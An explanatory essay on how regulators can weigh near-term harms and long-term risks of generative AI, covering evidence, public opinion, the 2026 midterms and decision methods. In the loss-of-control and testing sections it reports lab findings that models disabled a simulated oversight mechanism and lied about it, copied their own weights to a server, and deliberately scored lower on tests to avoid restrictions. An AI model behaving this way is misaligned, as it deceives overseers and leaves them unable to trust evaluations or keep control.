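# How regulators should act on long-term risks from generative AI under uncertainty

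## Near-term harms, long-term risks and what regulators can know about each

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video or code from patterns in their training data. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, regulators in the United States, Europe and China have had to decide how to respond to these systems while knowing a good deal about some of their effects and very little about others. Officials and researchers often sort the problems into near-term harms, which are already occurring and can be documented, and long-term risks, whose likelihood, size or form nobody can yet establish from experience.

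Voice-cloning scams are a near-term harm. The caller sounds like a daughter in trouble or a chief executive and asks for money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes executives who authorised transfers of millions and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to impostors. An investigator can interview the victim and follow the transfer, but cannot say how common the crime is. Embarrassed victims keep quiet, and most of the evidence comes from incident databases because few researchers have surveyed whole populations. One study found that listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, which shows how convincing the fakes are but doesn't measure how many people lose money to them.

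An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Suppose an agent copies itself to other machines and its operators cannot shut it down. Regulators have no victims of such an event to interview. Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, the system would have to be capable enough and tend to use its capabilities against people's intentions, and its operators would also have to have given it the access it needs.

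Officials have mainly laboratory evidence about loss of control. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one experiment, a model was shown code that researchers presented as its own and copied it to a new server. Most such attempts failed in basic ways or were detected, and Bengio and colleagues judged that systems of the time could not bring about a loss of control. Their evidence ends before December 2025, so it does not cover the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the abilities needed for a loss of control or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

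### How developers make a model, and where the risks enter

A developer starts by collecting and cleaning a huge amount of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. Next, in pre-training, the developer runs this material through a neural network for weeks or months on tens of thousands or more specialised chips. Whenever the network makes a mistake, such as predicting the wrong next word, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. Developers do not program the resulting abilities by hand and cannot fully predict them.

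Post-training refines the model by rewarding the outputs the developer wants and penalising others, using people or automatic checks to judge them. The developer then builds the model into a product with filters, web access and other tools. The developer can release the model through a website or programming interface that it controls, or publish the weights for anyone to download, in which case nobody can recall the "open-weight" model.

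Capability risk comes from what a model can do. It begins in pre-training and keeps growing afterwards, because post-training, extra computation at the time of use and new tools all add abilities. A regulator who examined a model only at the end of pre-training would miss much of this risk.

Data risk arises from what a model was trained on, retains, collects or reveals. It starts when a developer gathers personal or copyrighted material for training, and arises again when users enter private information and the company keeps their messages to improve the product. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists the disclosure of sensitive personal data among the recognised social risks of AI. A data-protection authority can investigate this by asking familiar questions about what a company collected and why, while finding out whether a model can help with a cyberattack requires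 an evaluation, a test of what the model can do or tends to do.

Near-term harms and long-term risks both depend partly on training data. In 2023 researchers found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Filtering out such images can prevent a model from learning to produce more, and Bengio and colleagues report similar research on filtering out knowledge about biological threats. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has filtered its data, since most developers publish little about what they train on.

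### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that AI researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" to cover several questions at once. Some defined the first by the date of the problem and the second by how advanced the technology would have to be. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, each of which is a spectrum: capabilities (from today's systems to much more advanced ones), impacts (from immediate to far in the future), certainty (from well understood to speculative) and extremity (from impacts of any scale to only very large ones). A system already in use can have consequences that last for generations. They give the example of applications that rely on large amounts of data, which may be changing norms of privacy.

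The confusion has practical consequences. Prunkl and Whittlestone recall that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. They disagreed about whether work on the problem was worthwhile today, which they could not settle by arguing over when superhuman AI would arrive.

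The useful questions for a regulator are when a harm would occur, how certain it is, how severe it would be and whether it could be reversed. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention reversibility only in passing, when they ask whether current systems might have irreversible effects on inequality, but it matters a great deal to a regulator deciding whether it can safely wait. The entries on certainty below draw mainly on Bengio and colleagues, while those on severity and reversibility are rough judgements.

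| Harm | When | How certain | How severe | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | Now | Documented, frequency unknown | Small sums to millions per case | Sometimes, if a bank recovers the money |
| Disclosure of personal data | Now | Documented, frequency unknown | Depends on the data | Rarely, once others hold copies |
| Fewer jobs for early-career workers | Now and over years | Studies conflict | Depends on how far automation goes | Partly; retraining has mixed results |
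| Help for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon | Unclear | Several developers could not rule it out in 2025 | Possibly mass casualties | No |
| Loss of control over an agent | Unclear | Experts disagree; evidence mostly from laboratories | Possibly extreme | Barely or not at all, by definition |

AI may well be affecting jobs already, but nobody will know the size of the effect for years, so it fits neither the near-term nor the long-term category. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between exposure to AI and overall employment, while other research found that employment had declined since late 2022 among young workers in the most exposed occupations.

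Kasirzadeh goes further and questions whether the severe risks are separate from the everyday ones. People usually picture an AI catastrophe as one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk decisive and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and interact, making institutions less resilient until a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a serious problem. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals have used household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

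This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not try to establish where the critical thresholds would lie. But if the accumulative account is even partly right, ordinary work against fraud and data leaks also reduces long-term risk. An agency that handles complaints one at a time, however, would be unable to notice that the harms were adding up.

### Risk, uncertainty and the evidence dilemma

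In everyday speech, "risk" means anything bad that might happen, but in a stricter sense it is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. In a hypothetical example from Kasirzadeh, a medical chatbot gives incorrect advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. This can be calculated because someone could count the consultations and errors. The risk of voice-clone fraud could be calculated in the same way, and better reporting would supply the missing numbers.

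Uncertainty means that nobody can assign probabilities with confidence. Loss of control is an example, because there is no series of past cases from which to calculate a rate. Experts can still offer estimates. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon speed up so much that six years of advances would fit into two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. A regulator who puts either figure into a cost-benefit calculation gets a precise answer, but it depends almost entirely on which group the regulator asked. Formal methods exist for deciding without agreed probabilities, but officials first have to recognise that the probabilities are missing.

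Bengio and colleagues call this problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". Evidence about the risks of AI arrives slowly compared with how quickly the systems change. A regulator that acts too early may entrench an ineffective or even harmful measure, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Rules that base duties on the amount of computation used to train a model illustrate the risk of acting too early. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computation when the models run, so training thresholds may now be a poorer guide to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a solution, and their mandate excludes specific policy advice.

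The dilemma would be milder if experts agreed on where the technology was going. They did not in the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), when some placed the gravest dangers decades away and others within a few years. The 2026 edition has four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), all of which its analysts consider plausible:

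- Progress stalls. AI systems do in moments some tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need close human support.
- Progress slows. They become useful assistants that can work with a computer on a person's behalf.
- Progress continues. They complete many professional tasks that would take a person a month, with people giving only high-level direction.
- Progress accelerates. They match or surpass people in cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own.

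*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) stresses that the OECD attaches no probabilities to these futures. A licensing system that suits the fourth future would be an expensive mistake in the first.

### How quickly the evidence ages

A measure used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives some idea of how fast AI is advancing. *Measaring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the *time horizon*, and METR describes the method on its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, most of them in software, and have an AI agent attempt the same tasks. They then fit a logistic curve that relates the agent's probability of success to the time a task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task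 length at which that probability is 50%. Task length here means the time a human needs, not how long the AI runs.

In the 2025 paper, the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, a figure that had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A review by Bengio and colleagues, published in February 2026 but based on evidence from before December 2025, put the best models' horizon at just over two hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same month the review came out. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party reading of METR's data file, puts that model's horizon at about 12 hours.

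Part of that jump comes from how the time horizon is measured. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% although the model was the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days on the new suite and 165 on the old. If a law takes two years to pass, the time horizon would grow about 11-fold in that period with a doubling time of seven months, and about 48-fold with a doubling time of 131 days.

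Individual time-horizon estimates are not very reliable. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and the horizon falls to about 70 minutes if the model must succeed in 80% of attempts instead of half. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Horizons measured on one kind of work also do not apply to others. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by sight.

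The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most in 2025, and warns that developers could tune their models to these tasks, even by accident. One reader replied that the individual measurements are noisy but that a six-year trend, with similar trends in other datasets, is hard to explain away. That seems fair. An official can rely on the direction of the trend, and on the likelihood that last year's test results understate what this year's models can do. But a model's ability to complete long software tasks is not evidence that it would cause harm.

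### Acting before harm and after it

Before any harm occurs, an authority can write rules of conduct, require tests or make release conditional on a licence. Afterwards, it can investigate, fine or prosecute, and victims can sue for damages (liability). The two kinds of measure partly overlap, because the prospect of a fine or a lawsuit also deters harm in advance.

When officials act after a harm has occurred, they can examine an actual victim and loss and need not guess what a technology might do. This approach suits the voice-clone scam well if someone can find the scammer, which is harder when the scammer used an open-weight model. It suits other cases less. Bengio and colleagues note that harms from AI are difficult to trace to a particular design choice, that companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk, and that responsibility is spread over the model's developer,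 the firm that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user. Agents that work with little supervision add to the difficulty. Some experts nonetheless expect liability to play a key part in protecting victims. It can do so only where compensation can make up for the harm, as when a court orders a company to repay lost savings, and not where recovery is impossible.

Regulators who act before harm occurs avoid that problem, but they must rely on weaker evidence, much of it from tests. Models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and in some experiments they deliberately scored lower when researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other firms build it into their products, so no set of tests covers every use that people will find for it. Passing a test therefore proves less than it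 appears to. Acting early also risks burdening every developer with a requirement that turns out to be pointless.

Xavier proposes that regulators respond to harms according to the evidence for them. Documented harms justify immediate safeguards, while emerging ones call for monitoring and for triggers fixed in advance, so that stricter controls apply automatically when a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears. Xavier has not tested the scheme, and it depends on someone noticing when a trigger has been met, which is a difficulty for all early regulation of AI. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how a model performed in internal tests, and they may be running their most capable systems internally before any outsider can examine them.

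## What the public fears from AI and how fear reaches politics

Voters cannot inspect a developer's test results, but they elect the politicians who write a regulator's mandate and set its budget. In a poll of American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% said AI was moving too fast, 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". The Los Angeles Times reported the results in October in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center had asked 5,119 adults a similar question in February. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly. Pew also recorded 16% as "not sure", which probably explains why fewer people chose the middle answer than in the AP-NORC poll.

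The polls disagree more about the gap between the parties. About three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) found a much smaller gap around the start of June, 71% against 66%. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI may have changed Republicans' views over the summer, though the two pollsters also use different samples.

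It is less clear that worry is still growing. Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 52% were more concerned. The share was 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, so almost all of the rise came in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The overall share has been steady since then, but between 2024 and 2026 it rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. In a Quinnipiac University poll, however, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (The Star, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*, 2026).

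Americans are also more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked its question, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In a survey of 17 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, which Axios summarised in *Exclusive poll* (2023), 71% of people thought AI regulation was necessary. The share of people confident that the government could regulate AI ranged from 86% in China to 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain, though people in China may be less willing to tell a pollster that they distrust their government.

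### What people are afraid of

Job loss comes up in nearly every poll. McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans predicted job losses, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear.

Worry about privacy is about as common. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes an April 2026 Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 13% said it helped. Voters were less negative about job creation, where the split was 56% to 21%. Impersonation, which voice-clone scams rely on, was a common worry in Pew's 2024 surveys.

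Parents and teachers worry about what AI will do to children. One science teacher in Utah, who uses AI to write assignments, told the Associated Press that the government had to protect children, teenagers and privacy. Adults have similar fears for themselves. For *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common reason, which 27% of them gave, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically.

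Opposition to data centres is partly separate from fear of AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, from the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), attributes it more to electricity bills than to abstract fears about the technology.

Most people seem to take loss of control over AI seriously when someone raises it, but it isn't what they think of first. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, three in four voters agreed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Both polls put the idea into the question. When Pew let people name their own reason, 17% of those who rated the risks as high mentioned control, or about one in ten of all adults. In the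 Foundation for American Innovation's poll for *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters had to choose whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control was the greater worry, and they leaned towards economic disruption.

### Where experts and the public disagree

In 2024 Pew put many of the same questions to 5,410 adults and to 1,013 AI experts. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report these results:

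| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
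| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | About 60% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |

The public and the experts hold similar views on regulation, though they disagree widely about the benefits of AI. Most of the experts also wanted stricter rules, so a regulator cannot dismiss the public's demand for them as ignorance.

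Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and their answers represent only those who replied. The mix of respondents matters because 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to benefit the country. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. Three-quarters of the experts expected to gain from AI personally, and knowing how to build a model does not make someone an authority on employment. They may still foresee some effects of AI before the public does. For example, 62% of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. One Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press in 2026 that he could picture driverless trucks running on his motorway around the clock.

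Experts also disagree about which dangers come first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which researchers question a panel repeatedly and share the group's answers between rounds. Each expert named the three areas of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8% of the experts named them. The centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%) followed. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, which is close to the public's fear of losing human skills, ranked eighth among these concerns and 20th of 24 in the experts' severity ratings.

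### From open letters to campaign money

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July, 72% of voters polled by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

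The letters may have contributed to this mood, but the jump in public concern that Pew measured between 2022 and 2023 also coincided with the spread of ChatGPT. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, gives a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT drew interest and investment into the field and concern about existential risk followed.

By 2026 AI company leaders themselves were asking for a slower pace. The industry letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage.

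People from the AI industry funded both sides of a midterm election fight over AI regulation through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which receives money from Amodei and Anthropic, wants stricter rules. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won seats in Congress. Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won.

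These success rates are weak evidence of influence, since Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. In the June primary for a Manhattan district, it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had designed New York's AI law. Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost. HR NEWS cites an analysis by *The Intercept* in which the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes their change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

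Candidates backed with larger sums in November did badly. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite more than $4 million from Leading the Future's network. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a known result. Crypto probably accounts for most of that money, since its main super PAC alone spent $166 million.

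### How much AI mattered in the midterms

The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had helped them. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) called the result a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. They pointed to Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio, who both campaigned on unease about data centres and defeated Republican incumbents.

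Exit polls give this account some support. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would harm society more than help it. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites polling in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their decision. But a voter can call any number of issues major. In the exit poll from CBS News (2026), about nine in ten said the same of government corruption, and about as many said it of the cost of living. When CBS asked voters to pick their single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

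Other evidence also suggests that AI played a secondary part. The AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 people, reported in WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups* (2026), found that Hispanic voters and households with incomes below $50,000 moved towards the Democrats across the country. Most voters said inflation had caused them at least moderate hardship. About seven in ten voters under 30 backed Democrats for the House. Worry about AI has grown fastest in this age group, but about six in ten of these voters said they were voting partly to oppose Trump.

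The exit polls may undercount anger about data centres, because a voter who blames one for a higher electricity bill could well answer "cost of living". To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would have to compare races where candidates campaigned on it with similar races where they did not. Without such a comparison, there is little evidence that AI decided the election, although it could plausibly have helped some candidates.

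Local ballot measures are more direct evidence, because people voted on the data centres themselves. Most proposals to restrict them passed. The Cato Institute, in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Cato is a libertarian think tank and generally sceptical of regulation, but its caution is reasonable here, because a vote against a nearby data centre doesn't show how people want frontier models to be tested.

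Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, asked the new House majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas. Such statements can change a regulator's workload whether or not AI affected how people voted. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in its ability to do so effectively.

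### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the 2023 letters objected that speculation about extinction would divert attention from harms already occurring, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested part of this claim. The first, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans. The second involved 3,000 people, half of them British, and the third involved 4,800 Americans.

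Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

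The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result does point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and with that many tests, some striking results will occur by chance. After they corrected for this, the effect narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051). The third study, which had more participants, found no such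 drop.

The experiments therefore count against the idea that people who worry about extinction stop worrying about fraud or bias. But the participants were online survey takers who read a few headlines once, so the results cannot rule out a slower effect from years of news coverage. The experiments also did not measure what happens inside institutions. A participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a legislative committee with time for one hearing or an agency with money for one team has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction and treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. Studying those effects would require tracking budgets, hearings and staff over time.

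### What fear should count for

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome is vivid and frightening, people react to how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He drew on an experiment in which participants would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If voters treat AI this way, a government that follows them could spend heavily on unlikely dangers and neglect common ones. Sunstein wanted officials to inform the public before giving in to its fears, although he also counted fear as a real harm to the people who feel it.

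Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated catastrophe as less likely than everyday harms and about equal in impact, so they had not ignored probability. This only partly answers Sunstein, who was concerned with what people demand of their governments as well as the odds they state.

His argument is also hard to apply to loss of control, because nobody has a reliable probability for voters to neglect. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A harm that is a thousand times worse but a thousand times less likely has the same expected loss. This reasoning supports looking into an unlikely catastrophe, but it does not establish how much a regulator should spend on preventing one.

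Defenders of public opinion also argue that voters should choose which risks to accept. An expert can estimate how many jobs a technology will eliminate, but has no special authority to decide whether cheaper services are worth those losses. Polls are useful evidence of what people value, but they are a poor way to predict what will happen. Past fears about AI have a mixed record. In 2023, many people considered it speculative to worry that AI systems would act outside their operators' control, but in 2026 AI agents broke into outside systems. By contrast, the World Economic Forum named AI-powered misinformation the greatest short-term threat to the world in 2024, but Cato found no serious disruption from it in that year's election or the 2026 midterms.

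Many critics distrust the warnings because of who issues them. In the 2023 Vox article *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, said that OpenAI had asked for regulation of models above a certain threshold, which would exempt everything it was already selling. Her interviewer concluded that companies support some measures to head off bolder ones. A commentary in Flux argues that warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than fixing the harms its products cause today.

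The charge was harder to apply to the whole industry in 2026, when Anthropic was funding a campaign for stricter rules and OpenAI's president was funding its opponents. Strict rules might still benefit a company that can afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals. But a company's warning can be true even if it has a selfish reason to issue it. Officials can ask the company for test results that outsiders can check, and see whether its proposed rules would also restrict the products it already sells.

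## Methods for deciding before the evidence is complete

Even with a company's full test results, a regulator usually has to act without knowing how likely a serious harm is. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have developed several methods for such decisions. The methods rely on different information, so a method that helps with one risk can be useless for another.

### Break-even analysis

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an official compares the expected cost of a harm with the cost of preventing it. When the probability of the harm is unknown, the official can instead calculate how likely the harm would have to be to justify the cost of a rule.

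Suppose a rule costs C a year, the harm would do damage D, and the rule removes a share e of the chance that the harm occurs. If the yearly probability without the rule is p, the rule prevents an expected loss of p × e × D. It pays for itself when that exceeds C, which means when

p > C / (e × D)

A testing requirement might cost $1 billion a year and remove 10% of the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The break-even probability is then 1% a year, which is the $1 billion cost divided by $100 billion (10% of the $1 trillion loss). Two officials who put the yearly chance at 3% and 20% should both support the rule, despite their disagreement.

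The value of e is often the hardest to find, because nobody has tried the rule yet. With the same cost and damage, the answer changes a great deal:

| Share of the danger the rule removes (e) | Yearly probability at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

If an official knows only that e, the share of the risk that the rule removes, lies between 1% and 50%, the break-even probability is between 0.2% and 10%. If e is below 0.1%, the rule is not justified even if the catastrophe is certain. If the rule makes things worse, for example by driving developers to a country with weaker safeguards, e is negative and no probability justifies the rule. The official can also start from a probability and solve for e. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2%, the rule has to remove at least 5% of that risk. Researchers could then look for evidence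 on whether it does, for instance by planting a dangerous ability in a model and checking how often testers find it.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, explains when this method works. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it even without knowing where in that range the benefits fall. Sunstein calls such uncertainty "bounded". But suppose a technology brings benefits of $900 million and might cause various exceptionally serious harms whose probabilities nobody can even roughly bound. The regulator can still calculate a break-even probability but has no estimate to compare it with.

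Treating every outcome as equally likely does not solve the problem, and Sunstein considers it arbitrary. The probability of catastrophe then depends on how the outcomes are listed. An official who lists "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gets a 50% chance of catastrophe, while one who lists two kinds of catastrophe separately gets 67%.

The law professor Matthew Tokson believes that people can estimate the risks of AI at least roughly. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) divides human extinction from AI into three steps and looks for precedents for each. The first step is that AI systems outperform people in general, and they already do so at chess and Go. The second is that such systems don't follow human goals, and one system trained to sort data found that the quickest way was to delete it all. The third is that humans die out as a result, and other species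 have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems. Tokson would estimate a probability for each step and multiply them. But if each probability could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%, a range that includes most of the break-even probabilities an official is likely to calculate.

The damage D may also be unknown, because nobody has yet imagined the harm. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already does something similar. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind speed and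 direction specified. In Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model, repeating this exercise produces better estimates than relying on past events alone. The underwriters would have no past AI catastrophes to work from, so their figures would still be judgements, but others could inspect and dispute them.

### Option value: when to wait

Option value is what a regulator gains by postponing an irreversible choice until it knows more. Suppose a company wants to release a model that would bring benefits of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes irreversible harm of 150. The regulator can compare four situations:

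- If the company releases the model now, the expected value is 10 + 10 − (10% × 150) = 5.
- If the regulator makes it wait one period, learns for certain whether the model is dangerous and allows release only if it is safe, the expected value is 90% × 10 = 9.
- If waiting teaches the regulator nothing, release in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5. The regulator should then refuse it, which leaves a value of 0.
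- If the company releases now and the regulator can discover and stop the harm after one period, at a loss of 75, the expected value is 10 + (90% × 10) − (10% × 75) = 11.5.

Waiting is better than immediate release in this example only if the regulator uses the time to learn something, though it need not learn everything. Suppose tests during the delay catch some dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. If they catch half of the dangerous models, waiting is worth only 2, compared with 5 for releasing now. Waiting is worth more than releasing now only if the tests catch more than about 71%.

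The regulator's ability to stop the harm matters just as much. Immediate release is still better if stopping the harm after one period costs less than 100. The same dangerous ability could therefore justify delaying an open-weight model, which nobody can recall, but not a model that the company can withdraw from its own servers.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they suffer damage that grows with the technology's power. At first nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but people become more optimistic with every year that passes without one. If the initial probability is m and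 a disaster, should there be one, arrives at a rate of r a year, the probability after t quiet years is

m × e^(−rt) / (m × e^(−rt) + 1 − m)

where e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, m is 20% and r is 5%, so the average wait for a disaster is 20 years. The probability that one is coming falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40.

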